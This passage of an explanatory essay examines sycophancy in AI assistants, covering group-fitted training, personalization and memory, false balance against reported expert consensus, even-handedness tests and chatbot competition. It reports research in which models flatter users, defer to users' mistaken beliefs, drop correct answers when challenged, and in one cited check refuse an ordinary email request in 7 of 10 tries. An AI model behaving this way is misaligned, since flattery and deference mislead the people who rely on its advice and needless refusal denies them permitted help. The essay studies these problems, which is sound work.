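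To see how common this is, they asked 20 Malaysians to judge three AI answers to each of 107 prompts on local topics. Three of the raters saw each prompt, and each could accept any number of answers. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority approval, so a method that keeps only the winner would have discarded an answer that most of the prompt's raters accepted.

But the participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers, almost exactly what the study found. So the figure shows that people often accept several answers, but not whether they had good reasons to. Their written explanations are better evidence of that, and in them some participants defend the discarded answers on coherent practical or cultural grounds.

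Developers can do something similar with their own raters. Asking the same person again some weeks later exposes careless slips, because a slip is unlikely to recur. Asking for reasons can separate factual beliefs, which somebody can look up, from differences in values. The developer would then correct the factual errors and preserve the remaining disagreement. These checks matter for flattery because the 30 raters who prefer a correction may have noticed that the user has no savings, or they may just enjoy seeing people contradicted.

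## Does fitting a model to a group's values make it more sycophantic?

Developers can also preserve disagreement by giving each group a version of the model that answers as most of its members would. The case for this form of steerable pluralism is that ordinary models represent some groups poorly. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models questions from American opinion surveys and checked how often each model favoured a group's most common answer. The rate averaged 35% for Republicans, the lowest of 13 groups, and between 39% and 41% for the other 12.

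Better representation could improve advice. What someone should do about an ailing parent depends partly on what they believe they owe their family, and an assistant that assumes different beliefs will advise them badly. But a model that learns from a group's own opinions may simply learn to tell its members what they like to hear. Zhao and colleagues considered this kind of training a likely cause of sycophancy because the data are more opinionated than ordinary preference data.

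### Respecting a value and endorsing a false claim

Suppose a user whose religion forbids earning interest asks where to put their savings. An assistant that leaves out bonds and describes the investments their religion permits is respecting a value. It should still explain how risky those investments are, using the same figures it would give anyone else.

Suppose a user with diabetes asks whether to switch from insulin to a herbal remedy that many people in their community believe can replace it. An assistant that says yes because the community would say yes endorses a false claim, and the user could die. A rough test is whether the assistant would make the same factual statements to a user from a different group.

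Tolety, Mika and colleagues similarly argue, in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, that when a question has a verifiable answer, personalization should affect only the style of the reply. They consider the risk of sycophancy greatest on subjective questions, where it is hard to tell that a model has merely echoed the user because there is no correct answer to check the reply against. They leave open whether agreeing with a harmless opinion is sycophantic in such cases.

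Survey data fall on both sides of this line. One question in Zhao and colleagues' training data asks whether people have reduced their working hours to balance work and family. Democrats most often said yes and Republicans no, so the two versions of the model learned to defend opposite replies. But the question asks what people have done, which is a fact about each person's life.

### How the researchers made 156 versions

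Zhao and colleagues started from OpinionQA, which pairs answers to Pew Research Center surveys with the respondents' demographic details. They divided the respondents into 13 groups by party, gender, education, income and marital status. A language model rewrote each survey question as a message a user might send, without stating an opinion. It also wrote replies that each argued for one of the survey's options without hedging.

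In each training pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply for a different one. The Democratic and Republican versions each learned from 28,170 pairs on the same 939 questions. The researchers kept another 265 questions for testing.

The researchers fitted each of the four models to each of the 13 groups in three ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used both replies in each pair. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, used only the preferred replies. The third method left the model unchanged and added a line to the prompt stating the user's group. This produced 156 versions, which they compared with the original models on seven measures of sycophancy.

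| Test material | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| 200 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | Validation of the author, acceptance of the author's account and indirectness, each scored from 1 to 5 |
| 1,002 factual questions, with and without a belief stated by the user | Accuracy lost to misleading beliefs, and the average change in accuracy across all stated beliefs, including correct ones |
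| 1,000 questions, each followed by an objection to the model's answer | Share of answers changed from right to wrong, and the net loss of accuracy |

None of the test questions stated the user's group, and the researchers removed posts that seemed to reveal it. Human readers could still infer the poster's gender in 18% of the remaining posts, but they could infer political orientation in fewer than 1%. The versions made by DPO or fine-tuning had little or no information about who was asking, so any change in their behavior came mostly from the training.

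### The worst-represented group fell further behind

DPO improved the match for every group, but by very different amounts. The table averages the results for the four models.

| Group | Match before | Match after DPO | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |

The gap between the parties doubled from about 6 points to 12, although both versions had the same amount of training data. This weakens the case for using group training to fix poor representation. The original models may have already leaned toward Democratic answers and moved more easily in that direction, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation. Differences by education and income were too small to distinguish from chance.

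Averaged over all 13 groups, the match rose from 40% to 47% with DPO, 45% with supervised fine-tuning and 41% with the added line in the prompt. Even with DPO, models usually favoured an answer other than their group's most common one.

### Sycophancy moved in several directions at once

The training had mixed effects on sycophancy. On the Reddit posts, the Democratic versions became more validating and the Republican versions less so, by about the same amount. After DPO, the Democratic versions averaged 2.9 on the five-point scale and the Republican versions 2.7. But when a user objected, the Democratic versions gave up fewer correct answers than the original models did, while the Republican versions showed no improvement. The Democratic versions changed 10% of answers from right to wrong, compared with 13% for the Republican versions.

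Validation and the two measures of yielding to an objection varied between groups by more than chance would explain. The other four measures did not, including the two of how far a user's stated belief changed a factual answer. Those two are among the closest of the seven to user-dependent agreement, or λ.

The shifts went in opposite directions, so a single average hid at least half of the movement. Nine of the 52 versions trained by DPO would have looked almost unchanged on an average score, even though at least one measure for each had moved by more than a standard deviation.

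The training method also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning made all 52 of its versions more direct, by more than one point out of five, probably because the replies they imitated never hedged. It made most of them less validating, but nearly all of them more accepting of the user's account. Misleading beliefs also lowered their accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 5.1 for the DPO versions, so a model can sound less flattering and still defer more. DPO stayed closer to the original models' style, and matched the group's opinions better than fine-tuning did in 83% of comparisons.

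Some of the movement was probably not deference. In one post, a father had refused to let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. One model's Democratic version called him a concerned and involved parent but questioned his decision. Its Republican version told him, more coolly, that he was not at fault. The Republican version scored lower on validation, 1 against 3, although it was the one that agreed with him. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models absorb a group's views on subjects such as family obligation and judge each situation by them.

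The training data should produce this result, because the training messages contained no user opinion and the pairs therefore rewarded the same position whoever was asking. That should change a model's fixed lean, d, but it gives no direct reason for λ to rise. The evidence comes only from small models, each trained once per group and method, and the researchers did not test what advice the models gave about the same situation to users leaning each way.

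### From a group to a single person

Advice that leans the same way for every user can still feel like flattery to those who agree with it. Suppose 70% of a group would stay in a bad job until they found another. The advice from a model fitted to that group would be to stay, which would please the 70% and contradict the other 30%. In a narrower group, perhaps people of the same age, party and profession, 90% might agree with their model. If the group is a single user, fitting the model to the group's opinion means fitting it to agree with that user.

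Profiles and memory can fit a model to a single user. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reversed the preference recorded in a user's profile. This made 94.8% of responses switch to the opposite position.

If a neutral answer scores 0, d is the model's own lean, and λ is the effect of the user's preference, then the model's two answers are d + λ and d − λ. They fall on opposite sides of neutral only if λ is larger than the size of d, meaning that the user's preference outweighed the model's own lean. The figure may be higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers ran the test as part of an analysis of queries that had already produced sycophantic responses.

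The effect is smaller and less even in real conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recorded two weeks of chatbot use by 38 American students and condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models about ten conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

When models were given a user profile made from conversations, the share of replies that found no fault with the user rose by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly in GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. In the first three models, the full conversations had smaller effects of 12, 2 and 4 points. In a separate test of political explanations, models moved toward users' views only when they could infer those views.

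The way software condenses a conversation may explain part of this difference. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view, then asked a related question that the model could answer correctly on its own. GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on 5.7% of moral questions when it had the whole conversation, and on 41.2% when it had only notes from a commercial memory system. The notes tended to include the user's belief but omit the assistant's correction. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports a similar effect on factual questions, where a misleading memory raised one model's sycophancy rate from 24.3% to 52.3%.

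Personal information can also make a model more willing to challenge a user. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared nine models' replies with and without an invented user's demographic and personality details. When the user asked for personal advice, the personalized reply was more validating 66% of the time but more accepting of the user's framing only 27% of the time (50% would mean no difference). The models often used the details to suggest a different diagnosis of the problem. On moral conflicts, the details did not consistently change whether a model blamed the user. But in debates, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position 70% of the time.

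These results may differ because the profiles contained different kinds of information. Wang and colleagues' inversion test changed a preference that was relevant to the answer, while Kelley and Riedl's profiles described a person without giving an opinion on the question. A developer would need to test both kinds of profile on the same models to be sure.

### Diverse across users, uniform for each user

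Personalization can make AI advice look very plural. Suppose users are evenly divided on a question, and each of them asks several models whose fixed leans have variance σ². Across all users and models, the answers have a variance of

σ² + λ²

One person can see the σ² part of the variance by asking several models, but the λ² part appears only when comparing answers given to people who disagree. If σ² is 1, raising λ from 1 to 3 increases the total variance from 2 to 10, so an audit that pooled everyone's answers would measure five times as much diversity. Each user would still see a variance of 1, but the answers would be centred 3 points toward their own opinion instead of 1.

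Giving a model a user's profile can also narrow the range of options it offers that person. Wang and colleagues collected the suggestions that models made to 50 invented users on 100 open-ended advice questions, and marked which suggestions would be useful to each user. The 13 models they tested offered 71% to 87% of the useful suggestions without a profile, but only 34% to 53% with one. The missing suggestions varied with attributes such as gender, age and health, so different users lost different options.

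Users are unlikely to notice sycophancy in a personalized assistant, because they see only their own version of it. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that people who talk to a model for a long time and start to outsource their thinking to it may end up in an echo chamber. Asking a second assistant won't help much if it has a similar profile of them.

### Can limits keep the benefit?

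Tolety and colleagues propose limiting personalization without giving it up. They suggest letting users adjust how far an assistant adapts to them, showing contrasting views beside a personalized answer, rewarding models for dissent where a question invites it, and training models to learn "when not to adapt". These proposals have not been tested in experiments, and an obvious weakness of user control is that the people who most enjoy agreement can choose more adaptation.

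The strongest evidence for limits on this effect comes from changing what a model's memory stores. Bensal and colleagues replaced the extracted notes with summaries of about the same length that recorded both sides of the conversation. GPT-5.2's sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, while its accuracy on a separate test of recalling past conversations rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions reduced sycophancy only to 26.5% and slightly lowered recall. The researchers tested these changes on only one memory system, and their summaries had no way to reconcile old information with new, so the method might work less well over months of real use.

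Asking a model to reflect before it answers is easier but less effective. Wang and colleagues had models first consider whether the question required the profile and memories. This removed most irrelevant personal references, but GPT-5.4 mini's resistance to sycophancy rose only from 20 to 48 on a 100-point scale, compared with more than 99 when it had no personal information. The share of useful suggestions it offered rose from 39% to 45%, far below the original 87%.

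Some models seem able to use a profile without becoming much more agreeable. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in Jain and colleagues' study, and in Meta's tests a matching profile had almost no effect on one Claude model. Kelley and Riedl's results on advice suggest that an assistant can adapt its tone while keeping its judgement independent, although real users may mistake a warmer tone for agreement.

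An assistant could sensibly use a person's circumstances, such as a mortgage, while keeping their opinions out of its judgement. This would not always be enough, because in Kelley and Riedl's debates even basic demographic details made a model more open to the user's position. Developers could check the separation with an inversion test, which reverses the recorded opinion and leaves the circumstances unchanged. The reversal should barely change advice about whether to resign, though film recommendations should still follow the user's taste.

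## Should an assistant set out the range of expert opinion?

A profile tailors an answer to the person asking. An assistant could instead base its answer on something that doesn't depend on who asks, such as the spread of expert opinion. This is a form of Overton pluralism in which the assistant also states how much support each view has.

Suppose a user with a torn knee ligament asks whether to try exercise or have an operation. Of 100 specialists, 95 would start with exercise and 5 would operate at once. An assistant could spend half of its answer on each option, whatever the user hopes to hear. That involves no flattery, but the user may well conclude that specialists are evenly divided. Or it could spend 70% of its answer on the case for operating when the user wants an operation, and 20% when the user would rather avoid one. That is flattery, because the answer changes with the user's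 wishes even though the specialists' opinions are the same in both cases.

The assistant could also avoid flattering or misleading either user by telling both that about 95 in 100 specialists would start with exercise, because most patients recover without surgery, and that a few operate early because they think delay damages the joint.

### Reversing the user's view

As with profiles, the test for flattery is to reverse the user's view and see whether the reported range moves. Let b₊ be the share of support that an answer gives to B when the user favours B, and b₋ the share when the user favours A. Then

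λ = (b₊ − b₋) / 2 and d = (b₊ + b₋) / 2 − 5

where 5 is B's true share in percent. The three answers come out as follows.

| Answer | B's share for a B supporter | B's share for an A supporter | λ (points) | d (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 50% | 50% | 0 | 45 |
| Follows the user | 70% | 20% | 25 | 40 |
| Reports the split | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The equal-space answer passes the reversal test but is still badly wrong. Users who favour A would get a more accurate picture from the flatterer, which tells them that B has 20% of the support, than from the assistant that gives both views equal space. If equal numbers of users favour A and B, the mean squared error is 2,225 for the flatterer and 2,025 for equal space, so removing the flattery in this way improves accuracy very little.

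Asking more assistants won't help if they all give both sides equal space, because that shifts every model's answer toward the minority view.

The number of words about B can rise without any flattery, because a user who wants an operation may need a longer explanation of why most specialists advise against one. It would be better to measure B's share by showing the answers to readers who can't see the user's message and asking them how many specialists out of 100 hold each view. Their estimates would reflect the overall impression an answer gives as well as any figure the assistant states, and the two can differ.

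### Balanced quotes can mislead beside correct numbers

Journalists have struggled with false balance for much longer than AI developers have. Northwestern University (2022), summarizing its own researchers' study of climate coverage, reports that false balance can lead audiences to doubt a scientific consensus. *Consensus Handbook* (2024) reports that the public thinks, on average, that about 67% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, when the real figure is 97%. News coverage is unlikely to be the only cause of that gap, so experiments are better evidence of what false balance does.

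Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether opposing quotes mislead people who have already been told how many experts hold each view. In the first set of experiments, Americans recruited online saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, then estimated each film's overall score out of 100. Critics had largely agreed that five films were good and split over the other five. Some participants saw only the counts. Others also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such.

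People who read the opposing excerpts separated the good films from the mediocre ones less sharply. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the first version of the experiment, 0.35 in the second and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt before going on. The change in raw scores was small, with the good films losing 1.6 points in the first version and about 5 in the third. But the excerpts made people much less likely to think that the critics generally agreed. People who instead read two excerpts from typical reviews saw more agreement than those who had only the counts.

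The second study is close to the knee example. Koehler took four statements that a panel of leading American economists had voted on. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of them. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. It was split on the other two, including whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed). Each of the 393 participants saw one statement with the exact percentages, and some also read one short comment from each side.

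The comments made people see less agreement among the economists, but almost only on the two statements where agreement was strong. This interaction between the comments and the strength of agreement accounted for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement (a partial η² of 0.028). People who read the comments on those two statements were also less inclined to say that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

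Participants seem to have remembered the numbers better than these results suggest. Koehler also asked them to predict how many of another 20 economists would agree with the statement, and this was the only question on which the comments had no reliable effect. So someone may remember that 93% of experts agree and still feel that the matter is unsettled.

The effects are modest, and nobody in these experiments was asking for advice. Participants couldn't have had strong opinions about unnamed films, and few people have them about surge pricing for taxis. Koehler leaves open how people with firm views would respond. But the experiments also protected participants unusually well against being misled by the quotes, because a table of exact figures sat beside them. In an assistant's answer, the figure may be half a sentence among several paragraphs of argument.

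### Stating the weight of evidence

The usual remedy in journalism is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a reporter still quotes both sides but also says where most experts stand. As Koehler notes, the BBC has adopted this as policy, and the American broadcaster NPR has a similar rule in its ethics handbook.

Setting out the range of expert opinion helps, but only partly. In the earlier experiments that Koehler reviews, telling readers that one expert belonged to a small minority reduced the distortion from balanced articles but did not always remove it. One team studying the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism found that figures did more to offset false balance when they appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists who held the majority view. Readers seem to give a few words from a person more weight than a percentage, and the photograph probably gave the majority view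 some of that weight.

Koehler suggested quoting experts in proportion to their numbers, though the idea still needed testing. An assistant could do this more easily than a newspaper. If 95 specialists held one view and five held another, it could devote most of its explanation to the majority's reasons, mention the minority view in a sentence, and explain the case for it if the user asked.

Knowing what experts think may not change what a person believes. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, a critique of research on consensus messages about climate change, cites an experiment in which such messages did not affect people's beliefs. In another experiment it cites, they had no effect on support for climate policy and backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. This matters more for campaigning than for advice, where the aim is that users know the range of opinion before they decide,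 and some will reasonably decide against the majority. Conlon and Schwardmann found that even flattering chatbots supplied useful counterarguments, which suggests that a fuller range could help.

### Benchmarks of coverage

Researchers have begun to score models on how many reasonable views they include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, compares where several benchmarks get their lists of views. OvertonBench uses people's explicit judgements of which perspectives are acceptable. PluralEval and WildSCOPE extract claims from existing public discussions. VITAL covers disagreements in healthcare. A model's score depends on these choices, since it can't get credit for a view that the benchmark's designers never collected. The survey therefore recommends that designers record who judged each view to be reasonable.

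Scores for covering a range of views also depend on which model does the scoring. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way of training a model to cover more views, and uses a second model to judge whether an answer implies each view on a list. Replacing the second model with another raised one of the scores for an older method, Modular Pluralism, from 31.4 to 60.3. The new method beat Modular Pluralism under both judging models, so the rankings seem to depend less on the choice of judging model than the scores do.

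Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current ways of training models to follow instructions make them give too few different answers to questions that have many valid ones. Training on more than 40 datasets chosen for their variety of valid answers reduced the problem.

But coverage alone would not distinguish the three answers about the knee. All three mention both exercise and surgery, so each covers 100% of the views. A benchmark would also need to include how much support each view has to detect false balance, and the reversal test to detect flattery.

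### Companies' tests of even-handedness

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes a test that uses pairs of prompts. Each pair makes the same kind of request on the same political topic, once from the left and once from the right. An AI grader then judges whether the model helped both sides equally well. Axios reports in *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) that the test also covers how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer.

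Anthropic's standing instructions to Claude have the same goal. Fortune (2025) reports that they include the "Ideological Turing Test", in which a speaker must describe a position well enough that people who hold it would accept the description as their own.

| Date | Even-handedness score in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |
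| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%, Claude Opus 4.7 95% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, all 99% |

The first row comes from Fortune and the second from Anthropic. The latest scores appear in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated website. The site could find no details of how Anthropic graded that round. It also ran its own test of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, in which two AI judges from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 35 or 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. With so few pairs, the true rates could be as low as 82%. In a smaller check, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused to write an email to a Republican neighbour in 7 of 10 tries, and the Democratic version in 1 of 10.

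Graders don't always agree about what counts as equal treatment. In Anthropic's checks, AI graders agreed with each other on 92% to 94% of pairs, while people in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, when grading, sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. OpenAI runs its own test and said in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed less political bias than its earlier models. Axios quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

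Even-handedness in this sense mostly concerns the fixed lean, d. It requires treating left-leaning and right-leaning users equally well, which a model can do by agreeing warmly with both. Such a model would have a d of zero, but its λ could be anything. The measure of opposing perspectives partly guards against this, because a reply that only agrees with the user will score badly on it. Many of the tasks also ask for help with writing, and drafting a persuasive essay on request is not flattery.

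When experts largely agree, an even-handedness score can favor the less honest assistant. In the knee example, the flatterer tells B supporters that 70% of experts share their view and tells A supporters that 80% share theirs. The honest assistant gives them 5% and 95%. A grader who looked only for equal treatment would prefer the flatterer, because its two figures are nearly the same. Anthropic designed its test for political disputes, where a 95/5 split among experts is less common, but some political disputes, such as those over climate change, do involve one.

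*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a Swedish study in which six models produced just over 148,000 texts on 107 issues, such as whether to nationalise schools. The researchers compared the texts with Swedish parties' positions in that autumn's election. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, and most of the other models ended up near the centre of Swedish politics. Grok differed considerably on migration, crime and gender. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports an analysis that found larger differences among chatbots on political questions.

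Grok 4 had scored 96% in Anthropic's test a year earlier. The Swedish team may have used a different version, but both results could be true of the same model, since a model can help each side equally well when asked and still lean when it isn't told which side to take. The political centre can also differ from expert opinion, so a model that always lands midway between the parties has a fixed bias wherever the evidence favours one of them.

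### Federal neutrality rules

The United States government requires neutrality in the AI models it buys. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, sets out two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

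OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies to require compliance with the principles in every new contract for a language model. At a minimum, the agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users and a way for users to report violations. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

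Agencies have since written the principles into their own procedures, as the Department of Energy (2026) did in May. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued contract templates on October 20 and told its buyers that compliance is mandatory.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, relaxed its requirements after vendors objected. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency's new contract clause drops the ban on ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first. The government may still test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on October 19, and the law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final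 Language of AI Contract Clause*).

These rules target a model's fixed lean. The exception for user-prompted judgements would arguably allow a model to give conservative opinions to conservatives and liberal ones to liberals, as long as its facts stayed the same. The word "unsolicited" leaves a similar gap in the GSA's clause. The truth-seeking principle does rule out telling a patient that specialists favour surgery when they don't. But a bare list of both options contains no false statement, so false balance could easily comply with the principle. An agency could close much of the gap by asking vendors for reversal tests on questions where the spread of expert opinion is known.

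### When there is no 95/5 split to report

The knee example assumes that someone has counted the right experts. Suppose 400 doctors from other fields also have opinions, and they split 60/40 in favour of exercise. Then 335 of all 500 doctors, or 67%, favour exercise. An assistant could tell a user who fears surgery that only 5% of specialists would operate, and tell a user who wants surgery that a third of doctors would. Both statements are true, but the share reported for B depends on the user's preference, and λ is 14 points.

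The reversal test should therefore check whether the assistant names the same group of experts each time. A developer could prevent the problem by using two copies of the model. The first would look up the range of opinion from a neutral version of the question, and the second, which sees the user's whole message, would use that range to write the reply. Choosing the group still requires judgement. The economists in Koehler's study all came from elite American universities, and a panel drawn from trade unions or from other countries might have voted differently.

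Many questions people bring to an assistant have no expert answer. Economists can estimate how a higher minimum wage affects employment, but how to weigh a lost job against better pay for everyone else is a question of values. Similarly, a careers adviser has no special knowledge of how much misery a salary is worth when someone is deciding whether to resign. An assistant can report the range of expert opinion on the factual part of such questions and lay out the considerations on the rest. It could add survey figures on what most people would do, but these measure popularity, and a user may mistake them for advice.

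A vote count can also hide what the disagreement is about. When 4% of the panel disagreed with a statement that surge pricing for taxis raises consumer welfare, one of the dissenting economists wrote that it was "probably a good policy" but that some people would lose by it. The experts' reasons are often more useful than the percentages, particularly to a user whose circumstances fit the minority's reasons.

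Percentages look more exact than they are when the evidence is thin. If four of the five people who have studied a question agree, and they are a random sample of a larger field, the true level of agreement in the field could be anywhere from 38% to 96%. If 95 out of 100 agree, the range is 89% to 98%. It is therefore more honest to write "four of the five researchers who have looked at this" than "80% of experts". The count should also include experts who are unsure, since 35% of the economists were unsure whether automation was a central reason for stagnant wages.

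Local elections are a common case where evidence is thin. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude asked whom or what to vote for. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Few experts are likely to have published anything on these contests, so an assistant that bases its answers on expert opinion may have little to draw on where users most want its help.

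Experts can also be wrong together. Kish's formula applies to them as much as to models. If the errors of 100 specialists have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they all trained on the same few studies, they provide about as much information as three independent specialists. An assistant that accurately reports a 95/5 split among them will pass on any mistake they share to every user. It should present the figure as a fact about what specialists believe and explain what their view is based on, so that an attentive user has some chance of noticing weak evidence. Adjusting the answer to fit each user's own opinion would correct the experts' mistake only for users who were already right.

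An assistant that must always offer several views may invent some. Asked for both sides of whether muscle turns into fat, it can easily make up a plausible second side, and a percentage too. Requiring a source for every view would catch pure inventions, and OMB's memo lists citation features among the things agencies can ask vendors about. But people have posted almost every opinion online, so a source shows only that the view exists. The assistant also needs evidence of how many experts hold it, and where it has none, it should say so and give no figure.

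## Does competition between AI companies reward candour or flattery?

Better raters, reports of expert opinion, and reward models that record disagreement can help only if companies are willing to use them. Competition might make companies willing if customers leave flattering assistants for ones that give better advice, but it could do the opposite if customers prefer pleasant assistants to candid ones. Economists have asked the same question about newspapers, whose readers want to learn what happened but also like to see their opinions confirmed.

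### What competition does for news

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, distinguish bias that comes from owners or governments from bias that readers want. Competition is good at limiting the first kind, partly because it raises the cost of suppressing a story. Suppose a government would pay up to 100 to keep a story out of the news, and a newspaper that printed it alone would earn 15. The government must offer every paper at least 15, since any paper could refuse and have the story to itself. Silencing six papers would cost 90, but silencing seven would cost 105, more than the government is willing to pay.

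Rivals can also force a biased owner to print the truth. In the nineteenth-century Crédit Mobilier scandal, mainly Republican congressmen took bribes. One Republican paper at first called the accusation a lie, but Democratic papers printed the facts, and the Republican papers eventually reported just as many of them. Gentzkow and Shapiro presume that the Republican editors feared losing credibility, because some readers would learn the truth elsewhere. The same fear should restrain an AI company that trains its assistant to favour its owner's politics or its own products. That kind of bias is a fixed lean, d, and competitors have a reason to point it out.

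When readers want bias, the effect of competition depends on why they want it. Some enjoy having their views confirmed, as fans of a partisan talk-show host may, and they won't leave just because a rival shows that the host left something out. Others choose like-minded sources because they think those sources are more accurate, so a rival can win them over by exposing an error.

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, work out what happens with readers who enjoy confirmation. In their model, a reader's satisfaction with a newspaper is

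ū − χ·s² − φ·(n − b)² − P

where ū is the basic value of reading the news, s is the slant, n is the news as the paper reports it, b is what the reader already believes and P is the price. The number χ measures how much readers dislike slant, and φ how much they dislike contradiction. If f stands for the facts the paper has, then s is n − f, and the report that satisfies the reader most is

n = (φ·b + χ·f) / (φ + χ)

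which is a compromise between the reader's belief and the facts. If all readers share one belief, a monopoly prints this compromise and charges as much as readers will pay. Two competing papers print exactly the same compromise, and only the price falls. Neither can win readers by being more accurate, because readers like the compromise better.

The result changes when readers disagree. Suppose their beliefs range from −1 to +1, the facts are at 0, and χ and φ are equal. A single newspaper aims at the middle and reports 0. Two rival newspapers move apart because similar ones have to compete on price. They slant toward −1.5 and +1.5, beyond the beliefs of the most extreme readers, and report −0.75 and +0.75.

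So competition makes each newspaper worse, but it helps someone who reads both, whom Mullainathan and Shleifer call a conscientious reader. Each paper slants its coverage by leaving out inconvenient facts, and the facts missing from one appear in the other, so this reader can recover all of them.

### Why a second chatbot is not a second newspaper

Unlike a newspaper, which prints one version for all its readers, a chatbot can write a different version for each person. Each user is therefore like an audience that shares a single belief, and competing chatbots should all offer that user the same compromise. With the same numbers as before, the model gives these results.

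| Sources | Report to someone at +1 | Report to someone at −1 | What a person at +1 learns from checking every source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One newspaper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rival newspapers | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Two or more chatbots | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The rival newspapers have fixed leans, and each gives every buyer the same report, so their λ is zero. The chatbots have no fixed lean and a λ of 0.5. Each chatbot is less slanted than either newspaper, but checking the chatbots against each other doesn't help because, in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a person whose sources all slant the same way learns only what the least slanted one reports.

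This assumes that sources with the same slant leave out the same facts. If they leave out different ones, a user who collects their arguments can do better than one who averages their verdicts. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot mentioned a given consideration about 40% of the time when it supported the user's leaning and 26% when it opposed it. If five chatbots behaved this way independently, at least one would mention a supporting consideration 92% of the time and an opposing one 78%. The combined list would be much more balanced than any single answer. But nobody seems to have measured whether chatbots' omissions are independent, and models share many errors on test questions.

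Rivals also have less chance to expose a chatbot's flattery than a newspaper's slant, which is in print for any competitor to attack. Chatbot conversations are private, and if a user is happy with an answer, no other company is likely to see it.

### When biased companies can serve a user well

The newspapers in these models seek only profit. AI companies may also want their users to do particular things, such as buy a product. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that competition among companies that want different things can serve a user almost as well as a perfectly aligned model, meaning one that optimises only for the user's benefit.

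In their model, each company first commits to a way of answering, much as it does when it releases an assistant. The user knows how every assistant behaves, talks to them and then acts. Let u(a, y) be the user's benefit from action a when the true situation is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the benefit to company i. The theorem requires weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

|Σ wᵢ·Uᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

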